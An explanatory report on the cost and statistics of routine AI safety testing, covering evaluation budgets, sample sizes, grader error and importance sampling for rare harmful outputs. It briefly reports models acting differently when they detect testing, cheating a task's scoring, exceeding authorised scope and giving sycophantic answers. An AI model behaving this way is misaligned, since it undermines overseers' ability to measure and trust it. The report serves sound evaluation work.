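# Evaluation depth and cost in routine safety testing of AI models

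## What an evaluation budget pays for

Safety testing of an AI model means running the model on chosen inputs and checking its behaviour for anything that could cause harm, such as instructions for making a weapon, a lie to the user or an attempt to get around a restriction. Developers test their own models before and after release. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), nonprofits such as METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) and some companies test models that others have built. All of them have limited money, staff and time, and none can try every input that users will send after release, so much of test design is deciding what to leave out.

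The basic unit of an evaluation is the test item, which is one prompt, scenario or task, such as a question about making a toxin or an instruction to repair software inside a simulated company. A run is one response to an item, or one complete attempt at it by an agent. An agent is a model that acts in many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Language models generate text partly at random, so two runs on the same item can end differently. A grader, either a person or another model, decides whether each run is a failure, meaning that it shows the behaviour the tester is looking for. The failure rate is the share of runs that fail, averaged over a stated set of items. Developers test finished products and also checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during or after training.

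In a static test, the tester fixes the items before running the model. In red-teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and search for failures. Red-teaming is adaptive when each attempt depends on how the model answered earlier ones. Static tests make it easy to compare one version of a model with the next. Adaptive red-teaming makes that comparison harder, but it can find failures that nobody anticipated.

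Testers also separate what a model can do from what it tends to do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, includes both kinds of result. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark (a standard set of items with a scoring rule). OpenAI also measured how often a model facing a difficult or impossible task went outside its authorised scope. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. When testing for a capability, the tester wants the model's best effort, and one success can be enough to show that a dangerous skill exists. Such a success counts as a failure in the sense used here. When testing for a tendency, the tester wants to know how often the behaviour occurs in something like ordinary use, which is harder to establish when the model can tell that it is being tested.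 Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, describes this problem, known as evaluation awareness, in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

### The cost formula

A simple formula covers most of the money:

**cost = items × runs per item × (tokens per run × price per token + grading per run) + staff hours × hourly rate**

Models read and write text in tokens, which are chunks usually a little shorter than a word, and providers charge by the token. Staff hours go into writing test items, repairing broken runs and reading transcripts.

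*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), an AISI paper, gives the example of a suite of 200 tasks, each a group of 1,000 items on one subject. Running every item five times requires a million calls to a single model. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists rates that can be used to price those calls. In mid-November 2026, OpenAI charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest model, and $2 and $10 for GPT-6.2 Sol.

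If each item is 500 tokens long and each answer 1,000, a run on Astra costs 4.4 cents, and a million runs cost $44,000. If Sol grades every answer, reading 2,000 tokens (the item, the answer and the grading instructions) and writing 100, that adds half a cent per run, or $5,000, for a total of $49,000 before staff time. If Sol is also the model being tested, the total is $16,000. These costs depend heavily on the length of the answers. At 10,000 tokens per answer, which a model that reasons at length before replying can easily reach, the million Astra runs cost about $404,000 before grading.

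Calendar time is a separate limit, because extra money does not always buy more of it. According to Axios, outside testers often share one access point to an unreleased model and soon hit its usage cap. If the cap were 100 calls a minute, the million calls would take a week. Where access is open, running tests in parallel can save a great deal of time. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) cut the time to test agents from weeks to hours by spreading the runs over hundreds of virtual machines. Human work is harder to speed up. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes launching six runs on each task, about 1,000 in all. These need about a day in theory, but the process takes at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and several people review the runs in which the model may have cheated the scoring.

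### Four ways to add depth

A tester with money left over can pay for more test items, more repeats of each item, longer runs or a harder search. Each reveals failures that the others tend to miss.

| Added depth | What grows in the formula | Failure it can find | Why the other three tend to miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More items | Items | A harmful answer on a topic, or in a language, that the existing items leave out | They work over the same ground again |
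| More repeats | Runs per item | A failure that an ordinary prompt sets off once in several hundred runs | A few runs on each item usually come out clean |
| Longer runs | Tokens per run | A destructive act, or a dangerous skill, that appears only hundreds of steps into a task | The run stops too early |
| Harder search | Runs per item and staff hours | A harmful answer that only a purpose-built prompt draws out | Finding the prompt takes many tries, each adjusted to the last reply |

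The divisions are not strict, since a red-teamer may come across a topic that the item writers forgot, and a very large set of items will turn up some failures that are rare on any single prompt. Repeats measure the per-item failure probability, which is the chance that one run on a given item fails. A suite with a low average failure probability can still include a few items where it is high. Longer runs need a larger token budget, which is the most text that a model may process or produce in one run. A harder search needs a larger attempt budget, which is the number of tries the red-teamer gets.

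The cost of evaluation runs depends mainly on the number of items, the number of repeats and the tokens per run. These multiply, so increasing several at once is expensive. Doubling the items and the repeats quadruples the cost, and doubling the tokens per run as well raises it roughly eightfold.

### What testers have paid

Most public cost figures come from capability tests, but agentic safety tests use much the same setup, so there is little reason to expect them to cost less.

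Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, less than $2 each, and used 2.5 billion tokens, about 115,000 per run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), which draws on data from the same leaderboard, puts the median cost of running one agent on eight benchmarks at about $800.

Costs vary widely around these averages. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of evaluation costs, lists prices from $7.80 to $2,829 for a single pass through GAIA, a benchmark of questions that call for web research. The price depends on the model and on the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. More expensive runs do not reliably score higher. On one web-navigation benchmark, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and scored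 40%, while another built on GPT-5 cost $171 and scored 42%. For a more recent model, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* reports a cost of $3,013 for one pass through a nine-part index of general ability. The model wrote 42 million tokens, which at $50 per million accounts for $2,100 of that cost.

Grading can cost more than the runs. In PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents replicate 20 machine-learning papers, the runs cost about $8,000 and grading by a small model costs $1,320, according to the survey. A stronger grader would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 in all, about twice the cost of the runs. Some tests also need machine time that the formula above leaves out. One pass through MLE-bench, in which agents train models for 75 data-science competitions, takes 1,800 hours on a graphics processor, which account for about half of the total cost of roughly $5,500. The leaderboard's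 $40,000 covered a single pass. By the survey's estimate, eight runs of everything would cost roughly $320,000.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that hacking runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At GPT-6.2 Astra's full input price of $8 per million tokens, 50 million tokens would cost $400. Much of the gap is probably due to caching. An agent sends its growing history back to the model at every step, and providers charge far less for text they have already processed (40 cents per million tokens for Astra). Many runs presumably also end well short of the limit. AISI points out that the expense comes from needing many tasks and several repeats of each. At $10 a run, the million-run suite would cost $10 million, so agent suites tend to contain tens or hundreds of items.

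People are the other large expense. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks and records how long they take, to establish how difficult the tasks are. In the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026), Rein, a METR researcher, guessed that these human baselines had cost at least tens of thousands of dollars for the main set of tasks, and possibly low hundreds of thousands. Rein thought creating the tasks was still the most expensive part.

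Prices for expert red-teaming are harder to find, so the figure here is an estimate. METR assumed $150 an hour for skilled machine-learning work in a separate study covered by The Decoder. At that rate, ten experts working one 40-hour week cost $60,000, and specialists in biology or software exploitation may well charge more. Materials can also be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark would require buying information about zero-days, software flaws that are not yet publicly known. One zero-day can cost $50,000 to $100,000, so a single test item could cost more than the million-call suite.

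### Falling prices and longer runs

AI is getting cheaper quickly, so one might expect this problem to solve itself. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling 13-fold a year. A 75% score on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, 0.04 cents. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, find a slower decline, five- to tenfold a year, using a different set of benchmarks and a shorter period.

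But these prices are for a fixed level of ability, and a safety tester usually has to test whichever model is about to be released. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their three benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Across all the models in their data, the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or went up. Newer models are often larger and reason for longer, which has more than cancelled the savings per token.

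There is some dispute about how long the growth in token use will last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that reinforcement learning, training by trial and reward, helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs. If so, developers can get the gains only by paying for more tokens each time they use the model. Epoch AI replies that the cost of any given capability still falls fast and that the argument rests on little data. For testers, both points can be true, because last year's capability can get cheaper while the test of this year's model gets longer. AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that some frontier evaluations now require hundreds of millions of tokens.

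The trend varies from one release to the next. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model used a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks, but OpenAI charged two and a half times as much per token, so the cost hardly changed. Less than three months later, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's overall score at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also reports that both new models use fewer output tokens on demanding work. A tester therefore cannot extrapolate next year's bill from a price curve and has to measure tokens per run for each model.

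Grading is the evaluation cost most likely to fall as models get cheaper. A grader only has to recognise the failure in question, and the ability this requires stays fairly constant, so a tester can often switch to a cheaper model each year. This will work less well if the failures become subtler.

### Why routine testing is a special case

A researcher who tests a model for a paper pays once, but a developer who tests routinely pays again for every checkpoint, release and change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Even a small change to those instructions can alter the model's behaviour. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind an unchanged name without notice, which gives outside testers another reason to repeat their tests. Pilditch observes that a meaningful comparison also often requires running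 the older models again under identical conditions.

The number of times an evaluation is run can become very large. The developers of Pythia, a family of small research models, released 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models, or 2,464 in total. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites researchers who studied the cost of this testing and warned that evaluating the checkpoints could cost more than the original training.

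Repeated testing also changes which costs matter. A developer can reuse a well-made item or a human baseline, so a high initial price may be worth paying, at least until models learn the items. The developer has to pay for runs and human review each time. If a developer tests 50 times a year, the $49,000 suite costs $2.45 million annually at list prices, although a developer running its own model pays only for the computing. A budget of $100,000 a year allows $2,000 per occasion, which covers about 40,000 short runs with grading or 200 agent runs at $10 each, but leaves nothing for staff. A two-week review cannot keep up with weekly checkpoints, whatever the budget. Developers in this position can use a cheap screening test on most occasions to decide whether a deeper one is needed, and save deep evaluation, with its many runs, high token budgets or expert red-teamers, for the few versions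 that seem to warrant it.

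## How many test items and repeats a failure rate needs

A screening test usually produces a failure rate. If the rate rises from 1% at one checkpoint to 2% at the next, the tester has to judge whether the model got worse or the increase is due to chance. How reliably the tester can judge this depends on the number of runs, how many different items they cover, and how often the grader makes mistakes.

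### The standard error

Suppose a tester draws n items at random from a large pool, runs the model once on each, and scores a failure as 1 and anything else as 0. If the true failure rate is p, a single score has variance p(1 − p). The variances of independent scores add up, and dividing their sum by n divides its variance by n², so the measured rate has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one:

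**standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)**

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. With 20 failures in 1,000 runs, the measured rate is 2% and the standard error is 0.44 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, which here gives a range of about 1.1% to 2.9%. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many runs.

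When the failure rate p is small, p(1 − p) is almost equal to p, so the standard error over n runs is about 1/√(np) as a fraction of the rate, where np is the expected number of failures. Getting the standard error down to 10% of the rate therefore takes about 100 failures, however rare they are. That is about 10,000 runs at a failure rate of 1% and a million at 0.01%.

### Why new items usually beat repeats

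Now let the tester run each item K times. Every item has its own per-item failure probability, and these probabilities differ. Call their variance σ²_between. Results also vary from run to run on the same item, and σ²_within is the average of that variance over the items. The measured rate then has variance

**Var = σ²_between/n + σ²_within/(nK)**

Repeats shrink only the second term. If the budget fixes the total number of runs at N = nK, the formula becomes (Kσ²_between + σ²_within)/N, which is smallest when K is 1, meaning one response per prompt and as many independent prompts as the budget allows. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) includes a short proof of the same result.

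How much it matters whether a tester spends runs on new items or on repeats depends on how much the failure rate varies between items. Take two suites with an average failure rate of 2%. In the first, every item fails 2% of the time, so 10,000 runs give a standard error of 0.14 percentage points however the tester divides them between items and repeats. In the second, 2% of the items always fail and the rest never do. Running 10,000 items once still gives 0.14 points, but running 1,000 items ten times gives 0.44, because the nine repeats of each item always produce the same result as the first run. Real suites fall somewhere in between. In an example of Miller's, the questions' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A second run on each question cuts the variance by a third, while doubling the number of questions would halve it. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

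In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) compared two ways of using the same number of calls on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. Asking each question three times gave measurement errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as using the calls first on new questions and then, once those ran out, on new wordings of the instructions.

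The proof assumes that new items are free, which is seldom true of agent tasks. If writing an item costs c and a run costs r, minimising the variance for a given total cost gives

**K = √((c/r) × (σ²_within/σ²_between))**

If an item costs $200 to write, each run costs $10, and the variance within items is twice the variance between them, the best number of runs per item (K) is about six. If a developer will use the item on 50 occasions, the writing costs only $4 per occasion, and the best K drops to one. Routine testing therefore favours large suites with few repeats even more strongly than a one-off study does, as long as the items stay useful for all 50 occasions.

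Sometimes a tester wants to know only how a model does on a particular set of items, such as a fixed list of requests it must refuse. The first term of the variance then disappears, and only more repeats can reduce what remains. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Confusing the two makes results look too precise. For example, the published intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, reflect only repeated runs on those same tasks. These intervals separated four of 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing recalculated them to allow for the choice of tasks and of agent software, they separated none.

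### Items that resemble each other

The formulas so far assume independent items, but items in safety suites are often related because writers build many from one template, translate a prompt into ten languages, or set several tasks in the same simulated company. If each group holds m items, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the "design effect". Repeats are a special case in which the K runs on one item form the group and ρ is the between-item share of the variance.

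Test items that share a source can make a score much less precise. Miller computed standard errors for DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and found them three times as large after allowing for the shared passages. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 maths problems from a benchmark that generates many variants of each template. The score's standard deviation across draws was 2.7 points with 100 templates and 9.2 points with ten templates and ten variants of each. Coding tasks from the same software repository resembled each other much less, so 40 tasks from two repositories gave about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn at random from the whole benchmark. A safety suite that rewords a few dozen harmful requests is presumably closer to the maths templates, but the suite's author would have to measure this.

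If ρ were 0.2, a suite of 3,000 prompts made from 100 scenarios, with 30 variants of each, would have a design effect of 6.8. It would estimate an average as precisely as about 440 independent prompts.

Correcting the error bars afterwards works only when a suite has enough groups. The usual method resamples whole groups from the results. In Qiu's tests, 95% intervals made this way contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates and 53% of the time with two repositories. Estimating ρ from other models' results worked better, and a developer who tests routinely already has such results. For most of the designs with two or more repositories, ten earlier submissions to the coding benchmark were enough to predict the increase in spread for a typical new submission to within 3%.

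### Telling 1% from 2%

When a tester measures two models on separate sets of items, the variances of the two rates add up. Miller gives a general sample-size formula, which for one run per item and separate sets reduces to

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²**

items per model. The 1.96 sets the significance level: if the models are equally good, the tester will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power, here an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For rates of 1% and 2%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 items per model. Telling 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500.

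A short run on GPT-6.2 Astra costs 4.9 cents, including grading. At that price, testing two models on 2,300 items each costs about $225. With agent runs at $10 each, the same test costs $46,000. Neither figure includes the cost of writing the items.

Running both models on the same items usually lowers these numbers, because the models often fail the same items and those shared failures cancel out when one failure rate is subtracted from the other. In the most favourable case, the worse model fails every item that the better one fails, and about 780 items are enough. If the two models' failures are unrelated, using the same items barely reduces the number needed.

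Pairing also makes repeats more useful. Two checkpoints of one model tend to have similar failure probabilities on each item, so after pairing, most of the remaining noise in the difference between their scores comes from variation between runs of the same item. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that this within-item noise was typically the larger part. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models had to differ by 11 points for a significant result when Wang treated their scores as unrelated. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and adding many runs per problem reduced it further, to between 2 and 4. A run on a new item would still be at least as useful as a repeat, but a developer comparing checkpoints on an existing suite may have no new items to add. Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers,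 and the pattern may not hold for safety failures, which can be concentrated in a few items.

### Small suites and clean results

The rule of 1.96 standard errors relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent scores follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small tests and found that the rule produced intervals that were too narrow. With 100 questions, and true success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time.

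The normal approximation works much worse for safety tests, because their failure rates are close to zero. If the true rate is 1%, a test of 100 items has a 37% chance of showing no failures. The measured rate and standard error are then both zero, and the interval has no width. So a nominal 95% interval misses the true rate at least 37% of the time. The approximation is only reliable when a test produces a reasonable number of failures, so a suite of 10,000 items with a failure rate of 0.01% has the same problem.

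Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. Both take a line or two of code. For one failure in 100 runs, the normal interval goes from about −1% to 3%, and the Wilson interval from 0.2% to 5.4%.

When no run fails, the failure rate has a simple upper bound. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 runs with no failures, the 95% upper bound is 0.1%. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. This bound is one-sided; the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is higher, at about 3.7/n.

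The same reasoning gives the chance that a test of n runs shows at least one failure:

**P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

| True failure rate | Runs for a 50% chance of seeing a failure | Runs for a 95% chance | Cost of the 95% test at 4.9 cents per run | Cost at $10 per agent run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 299 | $15 | $3,000 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | $150 | $30,000 |
| 0.01% | 6,900 | 30,000 | $1,500 | $300,000 |
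| 0.001% | 69,000 | 300,000 | $15,000 | $3 million |
| One in a million | 693,000 | 3 million | $147,000 | $30 million |

For short prompts, money runs out somewhere below one in 100,000. For agents, it runs out near one in 1,000.

The bound applies only to the pool the items came from, in the proportions the tester drew them. If the 3,000 items are a random sample of real user requests, then 0.1% is a bound on failures per user request until users change their habits. If staff wrote the items, it is a bound on failures per item of the kind those staff write. Neither bound applies to an attacker's prompts, because an attacker does not draw them at random from either pool.

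The runs also have to be independent, and 100 items with 30 repeats each do not amount to 3,000 independent runs. Suppose 1% of the prompts in the pool make the model fail every time. A sample of 100 prompts misses all of them 37% of the time, however many times each prompt is repeated. The safe bound is 3/100, or 3%, which is 30 times weaker than the 3/3,000, or 0.1%, that the tester might have reported.

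### When the grader is wrong

The calculations so far assume a perfect grader. Suppose instead that the true failure rate is 0.01%, and the grader catches every failure but also flags 1% of harmless replies. A million runs would then produce 100 real failures and 9,999 false flags, so 99% of the flags would be wrong. The tester would see a flagged rate of 1.01%, compared with 1.00% for a model that never failed. Distinguishing these rates would take about eight million runs, even if the tester knew the false-positive rate exactly. The tester can therefore learn very little from the raw flag count about failure rates far below the false-positive rate. Nor can the tester apply the rule of three, which requires zero observed failures, because even a flawless model would produce about 30 flags in 3,000 runs.

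At higher failure rates, a tester can correct for the grader's errors. If s is the share of real failures that the grader flags and f is the share of harmless replies that it flags, then

**true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)**

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula from epidemiology, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models as graders. If the grader flags 6% of replies, an s of 90% and an f of 2% imply a true rate of about 4.5%. People have to label a sample of replies to estimate s and f. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small human-labelled set in the same way to decide whether a model's failure rate is below a set maximum.

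The correction makes the estimated failure rate less precise. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the variance of the corrected rate scales as 1/(s − f)², so a grader with s at 90% and f at 30% makes it about 2.8 times as large. The correction is impractical for rare failures, because the error in f has to be smaller than the failure rate itself. Estimating f to within 0.005 percentage points, half the true rate in the example, would take about four million correctly labelled harmless replies.

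A better remedy for rare failures is to check every flag. If a person needs two minutes for each of the 10,099 flags, this takes about 340 hours and costs about $50,000 at $150 an hour, roughly as much as the million runs. A stronger model could check them first for about $200 at Astra's prices. If its errors were as frequent as the first grader's but unrelated to them, only about 100 false flags would remain alongside the 100 real failures. In practice, both graders will probably misjudge some of the same ambiguous replies, so more false flags would remain.

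Checking flagged replies does not reveal failures that the grader missed. If it missed 20 of the 100 failures, they would be among about 990,000 unflagged replies, and a person would have to read about 150,000 of those for a 95% chance of finding one. Mixing in known failures and counting how many the grader catches takes less work, although invented examples may be easier to recognise than real ones.

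Graders also disagree about what a failure is. Messing had three models grade 141 replies to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The choice of grader accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score, and disagreements between graders about particular replies accounted for another 17%. Adding items does not reduce the variance from the choice of grader. Messing projects that using three graders, each with three wordings of the instructions, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the grading cost. A design with five wordings and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as the basic one and reduce the error by only another 5%. A second and third grader are therefore usually worth paying for before more repeats of the grading.

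### Do 20 to 50 runs per prompt suffice?

One study suggests that a prompt needs about 20 to 50 runs to estimate its failure rate. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) adapted a method from reliability engineering, where engineers stress a component until it fails. Broadwater took 90 prompts from the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024, five from each of 18 risk categories, and ran each up to 100 times on four models. The tests also varied the temperature, which controls how random the output is. Beyond about 20 to 50 runs per prompt, further runs added little precision to the estimated failure rates. Broadwater estimates that running 225 prompts 50 times each would cost 95 cents per model, compared with 6 cents for three times each.

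The study also found that a short test can hide differences between models. With three runs per prompt, two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3N E4B, scored 0.989 and 0.978 out of 1. With 100 runs, their failure rates were 7.8% and 19.5%. Repeats alone cannot explain this contrast, since they make an average more precise without changing its expected value. Applying the three-run test's scoring rule to the labels from the 100-run test gives Gemma about 0.88, which is too far from 0.978 to be chance, so something else must have differed between the tests. The grading is also uncertain, because a small model, GPT-4o mini, graded 72,620 replies and Broadwater checked 100 of them by hand. Even if all 100 labels were right, the error rate could be up to 3% by the rule of three.

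Running each prompt 20 to 50 times is reasonable for failures this common. If each prompt fails 20% of the time, 50 runs per prompt give a standard error of 5.7 percentage points for a single prompt and about 0.6 points for the average over 90 prompts. Most of the remaining uncertainty about the wider population of prompts then comes from the choice of prompts, and more runs of the same prompts cannot reduce it.

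For rare failures, the same number of runs gives a false sense of stability. A prompt that fails once in 1,000 runs will show no failures in its first 50 runs 95% of the time, so the estimated rate stays at zero and appears to have settled. Pilditch's proposed stopping rule therefore samples more cautiously once the measured rate falls below 1%. Seeing a one-in-10,000 failure on a particular prompt with 95% probability takes 30,000 runs on that prompt alone, and a suite may contain thousands of prompts. Researchers have started to estimate such rates indirectly. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested one such method, which still gave usable estimates when direct sampling with the same number of labelled runs found no failures for most targets.

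## Estimating a rare failure on a single prompt

A prompt can look safe after one run, or after 50, and still occasionally cause a failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of requests a safe model should refuse, and added no tricks to get around the refusal. Five small open models answered each request once, picking the most likely token at every step, and then 10,000 more times with random sampling. A grader model scored the replies.

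| Model | Requests with a harmful reply, single answer | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of requests rose from 5 to about 232 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 1 to 56 for Olmo-3-7B. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B up to about 1,000 runs per request, and less safe after that.

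Some of the rise could come from grader errors. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, then 63% of requests would show at least one flag in 10,000 runs even for a model that never failed. But the same grader flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, which implies that it wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of that model's replies. Unless the grader misjudges the other models much more often, most of Llama's rise is real.

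This exercise took 3.13 million runs per model. At 4.9 cents each, the price given earlier for a short graded run on GPT-6.2 Astra, that would cost about $153,000. Even with that many runs, the failure rates of the safer requests remain very uncertain. If a request fails once in 10,000 runs, the 95% interval for its failure probability extends from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800.

### Importance sampling

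Importance sampling, an old statistical method, gets more information from each run by sampling from a less safe variant of the target model that fails often. The tester then corrects for the difference between the two models. For one prompt, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the variant n times on the prompt and have the grader mark the failures.
2. For each failing reply x, compute p(x), the probability that the target would write exactly that text, and q(x), the same probability for the variant. A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, so p(x) is the product of the target's probabilities for the tokens in x.
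3. Give the failure the weight p(x)/q(x).
4. Add up the weights and divide by n, which counts the harmless runs too.

If h(x) is 1 for a failing reply and 0 for any other, the estimator is

**estimated failure probability = (1/n) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)**

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true value. The variant writes reply x with probability q(x), and that reply contributes h(x)p(x)/q(x), so the average contribution of one run is the sum of q(x) × h(x)p(x)/q(x) over all possible replies. The q(x) cancels, leaving the sum of p(x) over all failing replies, which is the target's failure probability. This holds only if the variant has some chance of writing every failing reply that the target can write.

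Suppose the target fails once in 10,000 runs and the variant fails 20% of the time. If every failing reply is 2,000 times as likely from the variant as from the target, each failure has a weight of 0.0005. About 100 of 500 variant runs fail, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500, or one in 10,000. The only error comes from chance variation in the number of failures, which might be 90 or 110, so the standard error is about 9% of the rate. Plain sampling would need 1.25 million runs of the target to be as precise, and 500 runs would show no failures 95% of the time.

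Real weights are never this even. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into a part due to the scarcity of failures and a part due to uneven weights. If r is the variant's failure rate, and v is the variance of the weights among its failures divided by the square of their mean, their formula gives

**standard error as a fraction of the rate = √((1 − r + v)/(rn))**

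When the weights are equal, v is zero and the standard error in the example is 9% of the rate. If v is 100, the standard error rises to 100% of the rate, which plain sampling could match with about 10,000 runs. The saving in runs then drops from 2,500-fold to 20-fold.

A variant that fails more often is therefore not always better. As a variant moves away from the target, r rises, but v usually rises too. Angell and colleagues compared many candidate variants on about 10% of the requests, chose the one with the lowest estimated error, and used it for the remaining requests.

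Longer replies make the weights less even, because each weight is the product of the ratios for all the tokens. Suppose the ratio for a single token varies by about 10%, independently of the others. Then v is about 1.7 for replies of 100 tokens, 54 for 400 tokens and 8,100 for 900 tokens. In the last case, 500 weighted runs would be less informative than 500 plain ones. Angell and colleagues tested only single exchanges with models that answer without reasoning first, though they also give formulas for reasoning models and for conversations. Agents can write many thousands of tokens in a run, so they will probably be much harder to test this way.

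### The measured saving

In tests by Angell and colleagues, importance sampling matched the results of 10,000 plain runs with 10 to 20 times fewer runs. They could estimate rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 runs. With 20 times fewer runs, testing the 313 requests would cost about $7,700 instead of $153,000, if a run of the variant costs the same as a plain run and finding a good variant is cheap. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts, each tested with 20 leading questions on two models. It helped more with sycophancy, which was rarer.

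The prompts account for part of the gap between this saving and the 2,500-fold ideal. If the target fails 1% of the time and the variant fails 20% of the time, even perfectly equal weights give only about a 25-fold saving.

The comparison provides little evidence about rates below one in 10,000. At that rate, 10,000 plain runs produce one failure on average, so the reference value is very noisy, and Angell and colleagues excluded requests where it was zero. Their method does return smaller estimates, including a probability of 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. Checking that estimate would take hundreds of billions of runs.

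Yang and colleagues got around this by choosing events whose true probability they could calculate precisely, such as whether a particular token appears in the output. For events rarer than one in 10 million, their version of importance sampling needed on average over 800 times less computing than plain sampling. But with 128 runs per estimate on GPT-2 Small, an old and very small model, the worst 5% of estimates for such events were still typically off by a factor of 16 or more. The appearance of a token is also much easier to define than harm.

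A precise estimate holds only for the exact wording of the prompt. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to make it more effective. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Phi-4 rose from less than one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. Plain sampling confirmed that rewording can raise the risk. Within 100 runs per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 11 of 100 requests in their original wording, and to 61 in the wording with the highest estimated risk. A tester who wants to know the risk of a request, rather than of one wording, has to use part of the saving to test rewordings.

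### Logit path extrapolation

Importance sampling uses only the target and the variant. In May 2026, Francisco Pernice of MIT and Santiago Aranguri of the AI company Goodfire proposed using mixtures of the two as well. Their method, logit path extrapolation, works on logits, the raw scores that a model gives each possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. At every step, the tester runs both models on the text so far and combines their scores:

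**mixed logit = α × target's logit + (1 − α) × variant's logit**

The mixture is the variant at α = 0 and the target at α = 1. Pernice and Aranguri observed that, once the failure rate is well below 100%, its logarithm falls roughly linearly as α rises. The tester can therefore measure the rate at several values of α where failures are common, fit a line to the logarithms, and extend it to α = 1 to estimate the target's failure rate.

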